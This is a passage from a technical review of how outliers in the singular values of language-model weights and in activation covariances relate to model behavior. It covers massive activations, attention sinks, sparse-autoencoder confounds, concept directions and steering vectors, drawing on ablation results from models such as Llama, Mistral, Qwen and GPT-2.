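| Mistral 7B | All 112,458 outliers | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% | 82.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama 1 7B | 139,423 from the bulk | 76.1% → 75.4% | 35.2% → 29.2% | 79.3% → 79.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 186,273 from the bulk | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% | 79.0% → 75.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47,676 from the bulk of the output matrices | 82.1% → 78.9% | 66.0% → 60.6% | 81.2% → 79.7% |
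| Llama 3 8B | 7,013 from the bulk of the value matrices | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% | 81.2% → 77.9% |
| Guessing | | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Removing the outliers from Mistral destroyed its performance on all three tests, so the model depends on at least some of them. It is harder to judge whether it depends on them more than on the bulk, because the bulk was removed only from other models, none of which also had their outliers removed.

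The two removals also match only in how many singular values they delete. In Mistral's query matrices, the outliers account for 87.5% of the sum of squared singular values, while an equal number of random bulk values would account for about 7%. Some of the difference in damage must therefore come from how much of the matrix each removal deletes.

Removing the bulk looks more harmful when we measure accuracy relative to chance. On MMLU, Llama 2 started 20.8 percentage points above chance and lost 12.9 of them, or 62%. On HellaSwag, it lost only 10% of its advantage over chance. Dewage and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge depend on information spread more widely across the spectrum, and they acknowledge that the bulk is not pure noise.

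The most striking result came from the last removal in Llama 3 8B, where zeroing about a quarter of the bulk values in the value matrices reduced MMLU accuracy to chance but barely changed PIQA accuracy. The missing directions may carry factual knowledge, or they may simply help the model connect answers with their letters. MMLU usually requires a model to answer with the letter of an option, whereas HellaSwag and PIQA compare the probabilities of whole continuations. A model that could no longer connect answers with their letters would score at chance on MMLU whatever it knew. The researchers tested only one random selection, so the result may also depend on which values it included.

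### How many of the outliers would noise produce?

Mistral's 112,458 outliers make up 34% of the singular values in its attention matrices. This share is surprisingly large, because a random matrix should almost never produce such values. Much of it is probably due to how Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance.

They estimate the noise variance σ² by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the matrix's longer side divided by its shorter side. In suitable units, the noise band for squared singular values runs from σ²(1−√γ)² to σ²(1+√γ)². Its midpoint is σ²(1+γ), so the estimate is right only if the median lies at the midpoint.

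In a square random matrix, the squared singular values crowd near zero, so their median lies below 2σ², the midpoint of a band that runs from 0 to 4σ². The median can be derived from *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013), which gives the same cutoff for n-by-n matrices in two forms, as 2.309√n σ and as 2.858 times the median singular value. Equating the two gives a median singular value of 0.808√n σ. Squaring this and dividing by n gives 0.65σ². Dividing that by 2 to estimate the noise variance gives 0.33σ², about a third of the true value.

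Dewage and colleagues describe their threshold as the standard Marchenko-Pastur one, which for a square matrix is four times the noise variance. With their estimate, it comes to twice the median squared singular value, when it should be about six times. About 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would then count as outliers. The same calculation for the smaller key and value matrices of Llama 3 8B gives 13%:

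| Llama 3 8B matrix | Shape | Reported outliers | Outliers in pure noise | Reported share of squared values | Share in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 37% | 31% | 90% | 72% |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 36% | 31% | 86% | 72% |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 33% | 13% | 75% | 25% |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 21% | 13% | 43% | 25% |

The reported shares all exceed those for noise, so the trained matrices have structure, but the number of outliers is a poor measure of it. Dewage and colleagues report about six times as many outliers in the value matrices of Llama 2 7B as in those of Llama 3 8B, and take this as a sign that the newer design stores less structure there. But Llama 3's value matrices are also a quarter of the size, because it shares each value head among several query heads. For pure noise, that change of shape alone would reduce the count from about 1,290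 per layer to 140, a larger drop than the sixfold one they observed.

The paper says that the median differs "slightly" from the formula, but for square matrices it differs by a factor of three. The Mistral experiment therefore shows that the model depends on the top third of its singular values, but not how much it depends on those above the correct edge. The error doesn't weaken the evidence that the bulk matters, because a correct threshold would be higher and the 7,013 values removed from Llama 3's value matrices would still lie below it.

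The best cutoff may be above the noise edge, even when the edge is correct. Gavish and Donoho studied how to recover a low-rank matrix hidden in noise. In units where the noise singular values reach up to 2, a signal of strength x above 1 produces an outlier near x + 1/x. In their theory, keeping this component leaves a squared error of 2 + 3/x², because its singular vectors are partly noise, and dropping it leaves x². A signal of strength 1.7 appears at 2.29, clearly above the edge, but keeping it gives an error of 3.04 and dropping it gives 2.89. Keeping the component gives the smaller error only when the outlier is above 4/√3, or about 2.31.

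This is the right criterion for someone who wants only to recover the hidden matrix. But a network's later layers may have adapted to the random part too, as they did in the network with frozen layers, so the cutoff that best recovers the signal may not best preserve the network's behavior.

### From weights back to activations

A large singular value shows that one matrix responds strongly to its right singular vector, but not that the network as a whole does. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so we could double the query weights of one head and halve its key weights without changing any output. The singular values of the query matrix would double, and some could cross the edge. In many transformers, each input coordinate is also multiplied by a learned scale factor just before it reaches the matrix, so large weights may only be compensating for a small factor.

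This second problem also affects how to read another pattern that Dewage and colleagues found. In all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, the query matrix has unusually large weights on coordinate 2,533 of the residual stream, and the output matrix has them on coordinate 1,512. In principle the residual stream has no special coordinates, but training seems to have made these two special. To learn how strongly the layers read from coordinate 2,533, one would have to multiply its weights by the matching scale factors.

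The overlap that Staats and colleagues measured connects weights to activations more directly, but it doesn't depend on how much the activations vary along the matching eigenvector. The match is also loose, because a dot product of 0.5 means that the eigenvector accounts for only a quarter of the singular vector's squared length. Still, 0.5 is far above chance, since a random vector's best dot product with any eigenvector would be roughly 0.1 in 768 dimensions.

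The removal experiments therefore show that networks use directions at the low end of the weight spectrum, but not whether those directions are activation outliers. Reporting vᵀCv, the variance of the activations along each removed direction v, would settle this. If the up-projections' singular vectors with small singular values lay along high-variance components, the layers would be damping activation outliers while still depending on them. If they lay along low-variance components, the network would be using directions that stand out only in the weights.

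Directions to which the unembedding matrix responds weakly can also matter. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) divides the singular vectors of the embedding and unembedding matrices into bands. It traces attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention despite contributing little information, to signals in the band with the smallest singular values. Moving an activation along these directions hardly changes the next-token scores directly, but it can change which tokens later attention heads attend to.

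## Why do the largest outliers often carry little content yet matter to the model?

In many language models, the largest outlier is a direction that mainly separates a few tokens, usually including the first, from the rest. An activation's value along this direction tells us almost nothing about what the text means, yet removing the direction can destroy the model's predictions.

### How a token gets a massive activation

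*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a value as massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median in its layer. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of about 40,000 values were massive. They were in coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Dewage and colleagues found unusually large query weights at coordinate 2,533 as well.

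Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced these values to one or two early layers. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP of the second layer produces them. For the affected coordinates, its output is approximately

c(s·x)²

where x is the rescaled activation entering the MLP, s is a fixed direction and c is a very large constant that differs between coordinates. The affected coordinates share almost the same s, so they become massive together and in fixed proportions.

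The first token triggers this because it can attend only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to every first token, and this map turns the token towards s. In seven models, more than 98% of tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks work similarly, because many early attention heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

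The values that the middle layers add to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive values already there, so the residual stream carries those almost unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that the middle layers trigger no new massive values. Near the end of the network, one or more layers cancel the massive values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

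### How a massive activation becomes an attention sink

Before each attention layer, the model rescales every activation to a standard length. If a token has massive values, this shrinks its other coordinates almost to zero. Because the massive coordinates keep fixed proportions, all such tokens become nearly the same vector, whatever word they came from.

Each attention head then computes a key from this vector, and the key is nearly constant too. In many heads, ordinary tokens' queries match this key better than any other, so the massive token receives most of the attention and is called an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token has anything useful to copy, and the sink takes the weight that would otherwise go to other tokens.

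Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sinks' contribution to the attention output was almost identical for every token and very similar across inputs. It therefore works like a bias, a fixed quantity that a layer adds regardless of its input.

The order of events fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that the largest value jumps two layers before attention to the first token does in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama.

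### How a few values dominate the covariance

Suppose a fraction p of tokens have the value A along some direction, and the rest have values near zero. The variance along the direction is then

p(1 − p)A²

In Llama 2 7B, the two massive coordinates of the first token average about 2,557 and −1,507, for a combined length of about 2,970. If every passage has 128 tokens and only the first has these massive values, the variance along their combined direction is about 68,000. The other 4,094 coordinates have variances of perhaps 0.25 each, or roughly 1,000 in total. The first principal component would therefore hold about 99% of the variance, even though it describes only one token in 128.

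With passages of 4,096 tokens, the same calculation gives PC1 a share of only 68%. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan report a similar effect in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share fell from 88% with 128-token contexts to 67% with 512-token contexts and 33% with 2,049-token contexts, which joined several documents.

In the middle layers of ten models, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They then recomputed the components without the first position:

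| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first position excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Excluding the first position removes most massive activations in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, because they occur mainly there. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B have more of them at other positions. In a larger sample, 1.4% of tokens had unusually long activations in GPT-2, compared with 1.9% in Qwen and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. Dropping only the first token may therefore leave a spectrum that massive activations still dominate.

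Delisle and Tan also tested what PC1 can predict. In eight models, it explained at most 1.4% of the variation in how common the current token is, while the rest of the activation explained at least 91%. They then trained classifiers on four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Classifiers given only PC1 averaged 38–40% accuracy, compared with about 35% for random guessing. Those given the whole activation averaged 79–86%, and removing PC1 changed this by less than 0.2 percentage points. PC1 did carry some information about a token's position, as expected of a marker of first tokens.

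### What this does to sparse autoencoders

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by the share of variance they explain. Let w be PC1's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction is then

w × (fraction missed along PC1) + (1 − w) × (fraction missed elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance outside PC1, 1 − w, is only about 0.001. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside PC1, where nearly all the content is.

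PC1 also distorts judgments about which features matter. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one from the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, the features ranked highest were less reproducible than features chosen at random. Of the top 50, 47 had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

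The explanation is that an SAE can build PC1 in many ways. Let v be PC1 and u any direction at right angles to it. Two features can have the directions

cos θ v + sin θ u and cos θ v − sin θ u

If both members of a pair are equally active, their u parts cancel and only v remains. The cancellation happens for any u, so different training runs produce different pairs, or larger groups that work in the same way.

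Removing one member of a pair breaks the cancellation. Suppose θ is 80 degrees and the activation's value along PC1 is a. The reconstruction then loses half of a along PC1 and gains an error of 2.8a along u, a direction unrelated to the original activation. Removing both features would leave no error along u.

To test this, Delisle and Tan split each important feature's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. They removed the top 50 features in GPT-2 one at a time and added up the increases in loss. The total was 4.83 when they removed whole features, 4.71 for only the part outside PC1, and 0.06 for only the part along PC1. Most of the damage from removing a single feature therefore comes from the broken cancellation, so it is weak evidence of how much GPT-2 depends on PC1.

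Removing features together gives a different result from removing them one at a time. Delisle and Tan did this in Qwen with 141 features that lean towards PC1. Removing the features' parts along PC1 raised the loss by 6.1, while removing their parts outside it raised the loss by 0.7. Qwen therefore depends on PC1, but ablating single features is a poor way to detect this.

Their remedy is to subtract the PC1 component before training the SAE and add it back to the SAE's output. In the models with irreproducible top features, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen, replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction increased the loss by 44% less than before, and the unexplained variance outside PC1 fell by a third.

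The new ranking was also better at finding features that control behavior. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 and patched them to try to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". This never worked with ordinary SAEs, but when they removed PC1 before training, it worked in 7.1% of cases in GPT-2, 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B and 2.0% in Qwen. Most of the gain came from the ranking, since keeping the ordinary SAE and skipping features aligned with PC1 gave similar rates.

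### Set to zero or set to the mean?

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive values at the layer where they first appear. In Llama 2 7B, setting four of these values to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to a number too large to compute and lowered average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead left both measures unchanged. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values also did no harm.

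Zeroing the massive values affects the model much more than setting them to their averages because they hardly vary from one text to another. The largest one averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so its squared average is about 330 times its variance. For a linear readout, zeroing it would therefore have about 330 times the mean squared effect of setting it to its average. The model's output depends on the value being present, but only a little on how it varies, so a claim that this direction is causal should specify which dependence is meant.

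Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
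| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The result for replacing massive activations with their mean holds up well, but the result for setting them to zero does not generalize. Some models collapse when these activations are zeroed, while others are barely affected. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse, so the size of such an outlier does not show whether a particular model depends on it.

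In both studies, "the mean" is the average over massive tokens. Mean ablation of a principal component normally uses the average over all tokens, which is very different. In the 128-token example, the overall average along the massive direction is about 23, so setting the first token to that average would remove 99% of the massive value, which is almost the same as zero ablation.

Delisle and Tan's measurements show how much the choice matters. They replaced the value along PC1 with its overall average, then with its average at the same position in the text, and measured the model's loss:

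| Model | Unedited | PC1 at overall mean | PC1 at mean for its position | PC2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 |

Removing a random direction changed the loss by at most 0.01 in these models. By the usual test, PC1 is clearly causal in all four. But GPT-2, Llama and Gemma perform just as well when the value along PC1 is replaced with a fixed value for each position, so they use almost no text-dependent information from PC1. In Qwen, the fixed values undo only part of the increase in loss, probably because some of its massive tokens appear at different positions in different passages, so averaging by position mixes massive and ordinary values.

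The PC2 results show that a component's importance does not grow in proportion to its variance. In GPT-2, PC1 has at least 28 times the variance of PC2, but removing PC1 raised the loss only 2.8 times as much as removing PC2. In Gemma-2-9B, removing PC2, the second-largest component, lowered the loss, so it was making the model's predictions on this text slightly worse.

Another of their experiments helps locate where the model uses PC1. In Llama-3.1-8B, they removed the PC1 component from the output of an early MLP that writes it, which raised the loss from 2.6 to 10.9. Restoring the correct PC1 value halfway through the network only reduced the loss to 10.8. Most of the damage had therefore happened in the layers between those two points, where attention heads had lost their sink.

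### Training a model without the outlier

A trained model's dependence on massive activations does not mean that language modelling requires them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of rescaling. The sink ratio in their results measures how common attention sinks are:

| Design | Perplexity | Largest value | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
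| Standard rescaling before each layer | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46% |
| Additional rescaling of each layer's output | 9.8 | 520 | 45% |
| A bounded function in place of rescaling | 10.0 | 153 | 61% |

The models with much smaller peaks predicted text at least as well. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier removed massive activations from a small GPT-2 by giving each attention head an extra learned key and value, which could serve as the constant directly. The modified model performed as well as the standard version, although Owen and colleagues report that this fix doesn't work in some other models.

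Massive activations seem to be one way to form attention sinks, the one that standard training happens to find. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) concludes that massive activations cause sinks, rather than the rule that attention weights add up to 1. That fits the order of events in standard models, but the network with the bounded function formed more sinks with hardly any massive values. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), letting each layer take a weighted selection of earlier outputs, instead of their plain sum, cut the average largest value from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention going to sinks rose slightly from 0.183 to 0.202.

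Massive activations persist under some changes to a model's architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests whether models create them because the residual stream has no stable place to keep a constant. It splits the stream in two and protects one part from being overwritten, but massive activations still appear.

The outlier can also grow without any benefit to the model. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained without weight decay, the largest value rose from 3,818 to 12,275, which would multiply its variance by about ten. Perplexity got slightly worse, and the sink ratio fell to 34%.

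Making an outlier larger has little effect because the model rescales activations before passing them to later layers. Suppose a first token has a massive part of length 2,970, and the rest of its activation has length 32. The activation is then about 0.6 degrees from the massive direction. Doubling the massive part would quadruple its variance but only reduce the angle to 0.3 degrees, so later layers would receive almost the same vector after rescaling. The model becomes less sensitive to the outlier's size as the outlier grows, so its variance greatly overstates its influence.

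### Outlier coordinates that favor common words

Unlike massive activations, which affect only a few tokens, some coordinates in the last layer have extreme values on most inputs. To find them, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, ran eight models on 50,000 fragments of Wikipedia text and selected each coordinate whose median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. They found between 4 and 38 such coordinates per model, out of several thousand.

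They then set these coordinates to zero, or set all the others to zero, and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly:

| Model | Outlier coordinates | Full model | Outliers zeroed | Only outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
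| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. With only its outlier coordinates left, OLMo predicted "the" for 21,532 of the 50,000 fragments. Without its outlier coordinates, Pythia predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. Macocco and colleagues conclude that in most of these models, the outlier coordinates push predictions towards common words. Favoring common words is a sensible default, which the other coordinates outweigh when a rarer word fits the context better.

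In Pythia, the 36 outlier coordinates added about as much to the scores of the words they favor as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. In OPT, the outlier coordinates' contributions to the score of the model's favored word cancelled out almost exactly, which may explain why zeroing them made so little difference. OPT and Gemma therefore both have very large values that they hardly use for their predictions.

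These coordinates need not be spectral outliers. A coordinate that is large on most inputs may have a large average but little variance, and the activation covariance excludes the average. Zeroing removes both the average and the variation, so some of the lost accuracy could come from removing a constant bias toward common words. In Pythia, the values of many outlier coordinates rose or fell with the frequency of the predicted word, so the variation probably matters too. Setting each coordinate to its average instead of zero would remove only the variation, separating its effect from that of the average.

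### Why do outliers line up with coordinates?

Nothing in a transformer's design makes one coordinate of the residual stream special, yet massive activations and outlier coordinates both involve only a few. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached unusually large values.

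Kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme, measures the effect. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation would have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

One possible cause of the outliers was the rescaling step, which in its usual form treats coordinates slightly differently. Replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Rotating the whole trained network hardly changed its loss, so the network was not relying on particular coordinates for precision.

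They then trained a network in which every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through its own random rotation. It performed as well as the original, and the extreme coordinates almost disappeared. The alignment with coordinates is therefore a side effect of training, and the network doesn't need it to perform well.

The main remaining candidate was Adam, the optimizer that updates the weights. Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's own gradients, so it treats directions along the weights' stored coordinates differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues concluded only tentatively that Adam was the cause, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination and could not rule out a cause they hadn't identified.

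Rotating activations changes the eigenvectors of their covariance but not the eigenvalues, so the alignment with coordinates cannot by itself explain why PC1 is so large. Optimizer settings also seem to affect its size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and varied the setting that controls how long past gradients affect its updates. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the largest value from 2,832 to 3,818, or about 80% more variance, while perplexity stayed at 10.1.

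## Do the directions that carry concepts lie among the outliers?

The largest outliers in a language model mostly mark a few special tokens, so we have to look elsewhere for directions that carry concepts such as tense, sentiment or truth. Several experiments suggest that these directions lie outside the highest-variance components, but they don't show that the directions fall below the noise edge. Whether a concept's direction is an outlier also depends on the text used to compute the spectrum, because a suitable choice of inputs can make the direction for almost any concept PC1.

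### Concept directions in 17 models

Acharya and colleagues made the broadest survey, using the covariance of the unembedding to study 27 concepts in 17 models. Ten of the concepts are verb forms, six are other grammatical contrasts, seven concern meaning, and four pair words from two languages. They also tried 15 more concepts of meaning, such as the link between a country and its language, and got nearly the same average result.

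They extracted directions in three ways. The main method subtracts one word's activation from the other's in each pair, then averages these differences over all the pairs for a concept. The second takes the SAE features whose activity differs most between the two sides of the pairs. The third trains a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two sides apart and uses its weight vector as the direction.

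The Gini deviation compares how a direction v's squared length and the total variance are spread across the unembedding eigenvectors. The eigenvectors are ordered from highest variance to lowest, and the cumulative share of v's squared length is plotted against the cumulative share of variance. The score is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal. It is 0 if v's squared length follows the variance exactly, and close to −0.5 if v lies entirely at the low-variance end. Directions from the main method averaged −0.282, and the average was negative in every model.

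Random directions also get negative scores. If the top 10% of the eigenvectors hold 30% of the variance, a random direction has only about 10% of its squared length along them, so its curve is at 10% where the diagonal is at 30%. In these models, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.28, averaging about −0.20, so only the remaining gap of 0.08 is evidence about concepts.

The four models in which concept directions leaned no further towards the low-variance end than random ones were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE. Acharya and colleagues also report a halfway point, which is the share of the variance covered by the time the running total for v reaches half:

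| Model | Gini deviation, concepts | Halfway point, concepts | Halfway point, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.436 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.396 | 0.999 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.364 | 0.927 | 0.849 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.199 | 0.908 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.159 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.140 | 0.738 | 0.748 |
| OLMoE | −0.076 | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| Average of all 17 | −0.282 | 0.926 | 0.758 |

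On this second measure, the difference from random directions almost disappears in the Llama 3.2 models and reverses in OLMoE, while Mistral follows the general pattern.

The main method could cause some of the lean toward low-variance directions. Subtracting the activations for two similar words cancels whatever the activations share. If the shared part lies mostly along high-variance directions, the difference will lean toward low-variance ones. To rule this out, Acharya and colleagues used SAE features and probes, neither of which involves subtraction. Both gave negative scores, but they tested these scores against zero rather than against random directions.

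In Qwen2.5 3B, the probes averaged −0.185 and random directions −0.175, compared with −0.272 for the main method. In Gemma 2 9B, the SAE features averaged −0.276. Random directions in Gemma 2 9B probably score about −0.28, because their halfway point is the highest of all 17 models. The extra lean may therefore be specific to subtraction, which is the artifact the researchers wanted to exclude.

Comparing concept directions with random ones also changes how to interpret their scores across layers. The average concept score fell from −0.009 at the embeddings, which Acharya and colleagues call near-neutral, to −0.171 after the first layer and −0.277 at the last. Random directions score about −0.20, however, so relative to them, concept directions start well towards the high-variance end and lean towards the low-variance end only in later layers.

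### Quiet in the unembedding, loud in the activations?

A direction's low score in the unembedding's spectrum does not determine how much the activations vary along it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average halfway point of 0.999 means that about half of a concept direction's squared length lies along eigenvectors that together hold about 0.1% of the unembedding's variance. These are fewer than a tenth of all eigenvectors, since the tenth with the least variance holds at least 1.5% of the total.

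Such a concentration could arise if the concept directions overlapped with a large activation outlier that has little weight in the unembedding. Attention sinks, for example, depend on signals of this kind. Concepts that appear weak in the unembedding might then lie partly among the activation outliers.

The survey grew out of a test of whether the unembedding's eigenvectors help map concepts from one language to another. The basic method finds the rotation that best matches one language's concept directions to the other's. A second version first rescales the space using the unembedding covariance, shrinking high-variance directions and stretching low-variance ones. Some theorists consider this rescaled geometry the natural one for concepts.

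Acharya and colleagues compared the real covariance with a fake one that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Across 17 models and four language pairs, rescaling with the real covariance beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and rescaling with the fake one beat it 51.0% of the time. The real eigenvectors were therefore no more useful for this task than random ones. The researchers attribute any benefit of rescaling to the damping of high-variance directions, but both rates are so close to half that there is hardly any benefit.

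### Adding the two ends of a concept direction

Acharya and colleagues also ran an intervention they call split injection. They projected each concept direction onto the top 10% of the unembedding's eigenvectors and, separately, onto the bottom 10%. They added a multiple of one projection or the other to the activations at four layers, then measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages.

At high strengths, both parts wrecked the models. The researchers therefore compared only the 13 of 30 combinations of model and strength in which neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. These are the clearest differences for each model:

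| Model | Perplexity increase, high-variance part | Perplexity increase, low-variance part |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 383% | 223% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.6% | 5.1% |

The difference is statistically significant in every model except Mistral. Acharya and colleagues set the 1,000% limit only after running all the combinations, which weakens the result. But all seven significant differences within the limit had the same sign, and five also met a stricter limit of 100%.

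We would expect some difference even if the directions had nothing to do with concepts, because a step along a high-variance eigenvector of the unembedding by definition changes the word scores more than an equal step along a low-variance one. The top tenth of the eigenvectors held 26–40% of the variance and the bottom tenth 1.5–2.6%. Just before the unembedding, a typical step within the top tenth would therefore have 10 to 27 times the mean squared effect of an equal step within the bottom tenth.

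Perplexity also measures disruption to the model's predictions rather than control of a concept. The researchers say they did not test whether the low-variance part alone still controls the concept.

They suggest that grammar occupies the high-variance directions and meaning the low-variance ones. In six of eight models, a classifier identified the parts of speech in English text better from the top tenth of the eigenvectors than from the bottom tenth, but only by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The bottom tenth did better in both Qwen 2.5 models, and in both models tested on Chinese. The concept directions don't fit the suggestion well either, because those for verb forms and grammar leaned towards the low-variance end about as much as those for meaning.

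### Steering vectors avoid the top activation components

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, compared directions with the activation covariance. They started with models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They froze the original version of each model and trained one vector per layer to add to every token's activation. On most tasks, these vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement.

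On four scientific topics, only about 1–2% of the vectors' squared length lay in the top 10% of the principal components, compared with 10% expected for a random direction. The researchers then trained vectors restricted to the top 30% of the components, and these did not recover the improvement. About 15% of their squared length lay in the top 10% of all components, compared with a third if it had been spread evenly over the top 30%, so even these vectors lay disproportionately in the lower-variance components available to them.

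These results show that useful steering directions lie mostly outside the top components, but many may still be spectral outliers. Cai and colleagues chose round percentages as cutoffs and did not compute a noise edge. With plenty of data and σ² set to the median eigenvalue, nearly half of all components would count as outliers, including many outside the top 30%.

Steering vectors also depend on how sensitive a network is to each direction, which can differ from how much it uses that direction on ordinary inputs. Suppose activations have variance 100 along one direction, with gain 0.1, and variance 1 along another, with gain 1. Removing either direction changes a linear output by a mean square of 1, so the network depends on both equally. But the gradient for a steering vector is ten times as large along the second direction, so the first training step would put 100 times as much squared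 length along it. A trained steering vector can therefore have little component along an outlier direction that the network uses.

Many different steering vectors can produce the same behavior. Cai and colleagues trained successive sets of vectors for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with each new vector at right angles to all the earlier ones in the same layer. The first set reached 67.5% accuracy on a science test, and the eighth still reached 62.0%. A successful vector therefore need not match a variable that the original model computes.

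The top components seem to matter for keeping a model working. In reinforcement learning runs that eventually collapsed, the changes to the activations initially lay almost entirely outside the top 10% of components. The share inside the top 10% rose before the score visibly fell, and kept rising as the model got worse. With the top-component part of the gradients removed during training, the runs stayed stable. Removing random, middle or bottom components instead gave results close to the unmodified runs.

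All these experiments used reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which may favor small adjustments to abilities a model already has. In the researchers' tests, fixed vectors were much worse at reproducing teacher models that had not been trained this way. Directions that carry a topic or a fact could have a different geometry.

### Easy features take up more variance

Small networks allow a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows which features the network has to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reported both with perfect accuracy on new data.

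At the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although each determines one of the two outputs. If the network predicts both outputs with equal confidence, removing either feature has the same mean squared effect on the output it determines. Because the hard feature has about a tenth of the variance, its gain must be about 3.2 (√10) times as large to have that effect.

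Intervention results are consistent with this calculation. Lampinen and colleagues moved activations along the average difference between inputs with and without a feature. This reversed the network's answer for that feature without affecting its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller movement, so the network is more sensitive to the lower-variance direction. Ziyin and colleagues derived the opposite relationship for layers in equilibrium.

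A researcher who keeps only the top principal components could miss others that the network uses. With the top two, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when at least four components were kept. Adding the third component improved neither output, even though it has more variance than the fourth, which contradicts the claim that larger outliers matter more.

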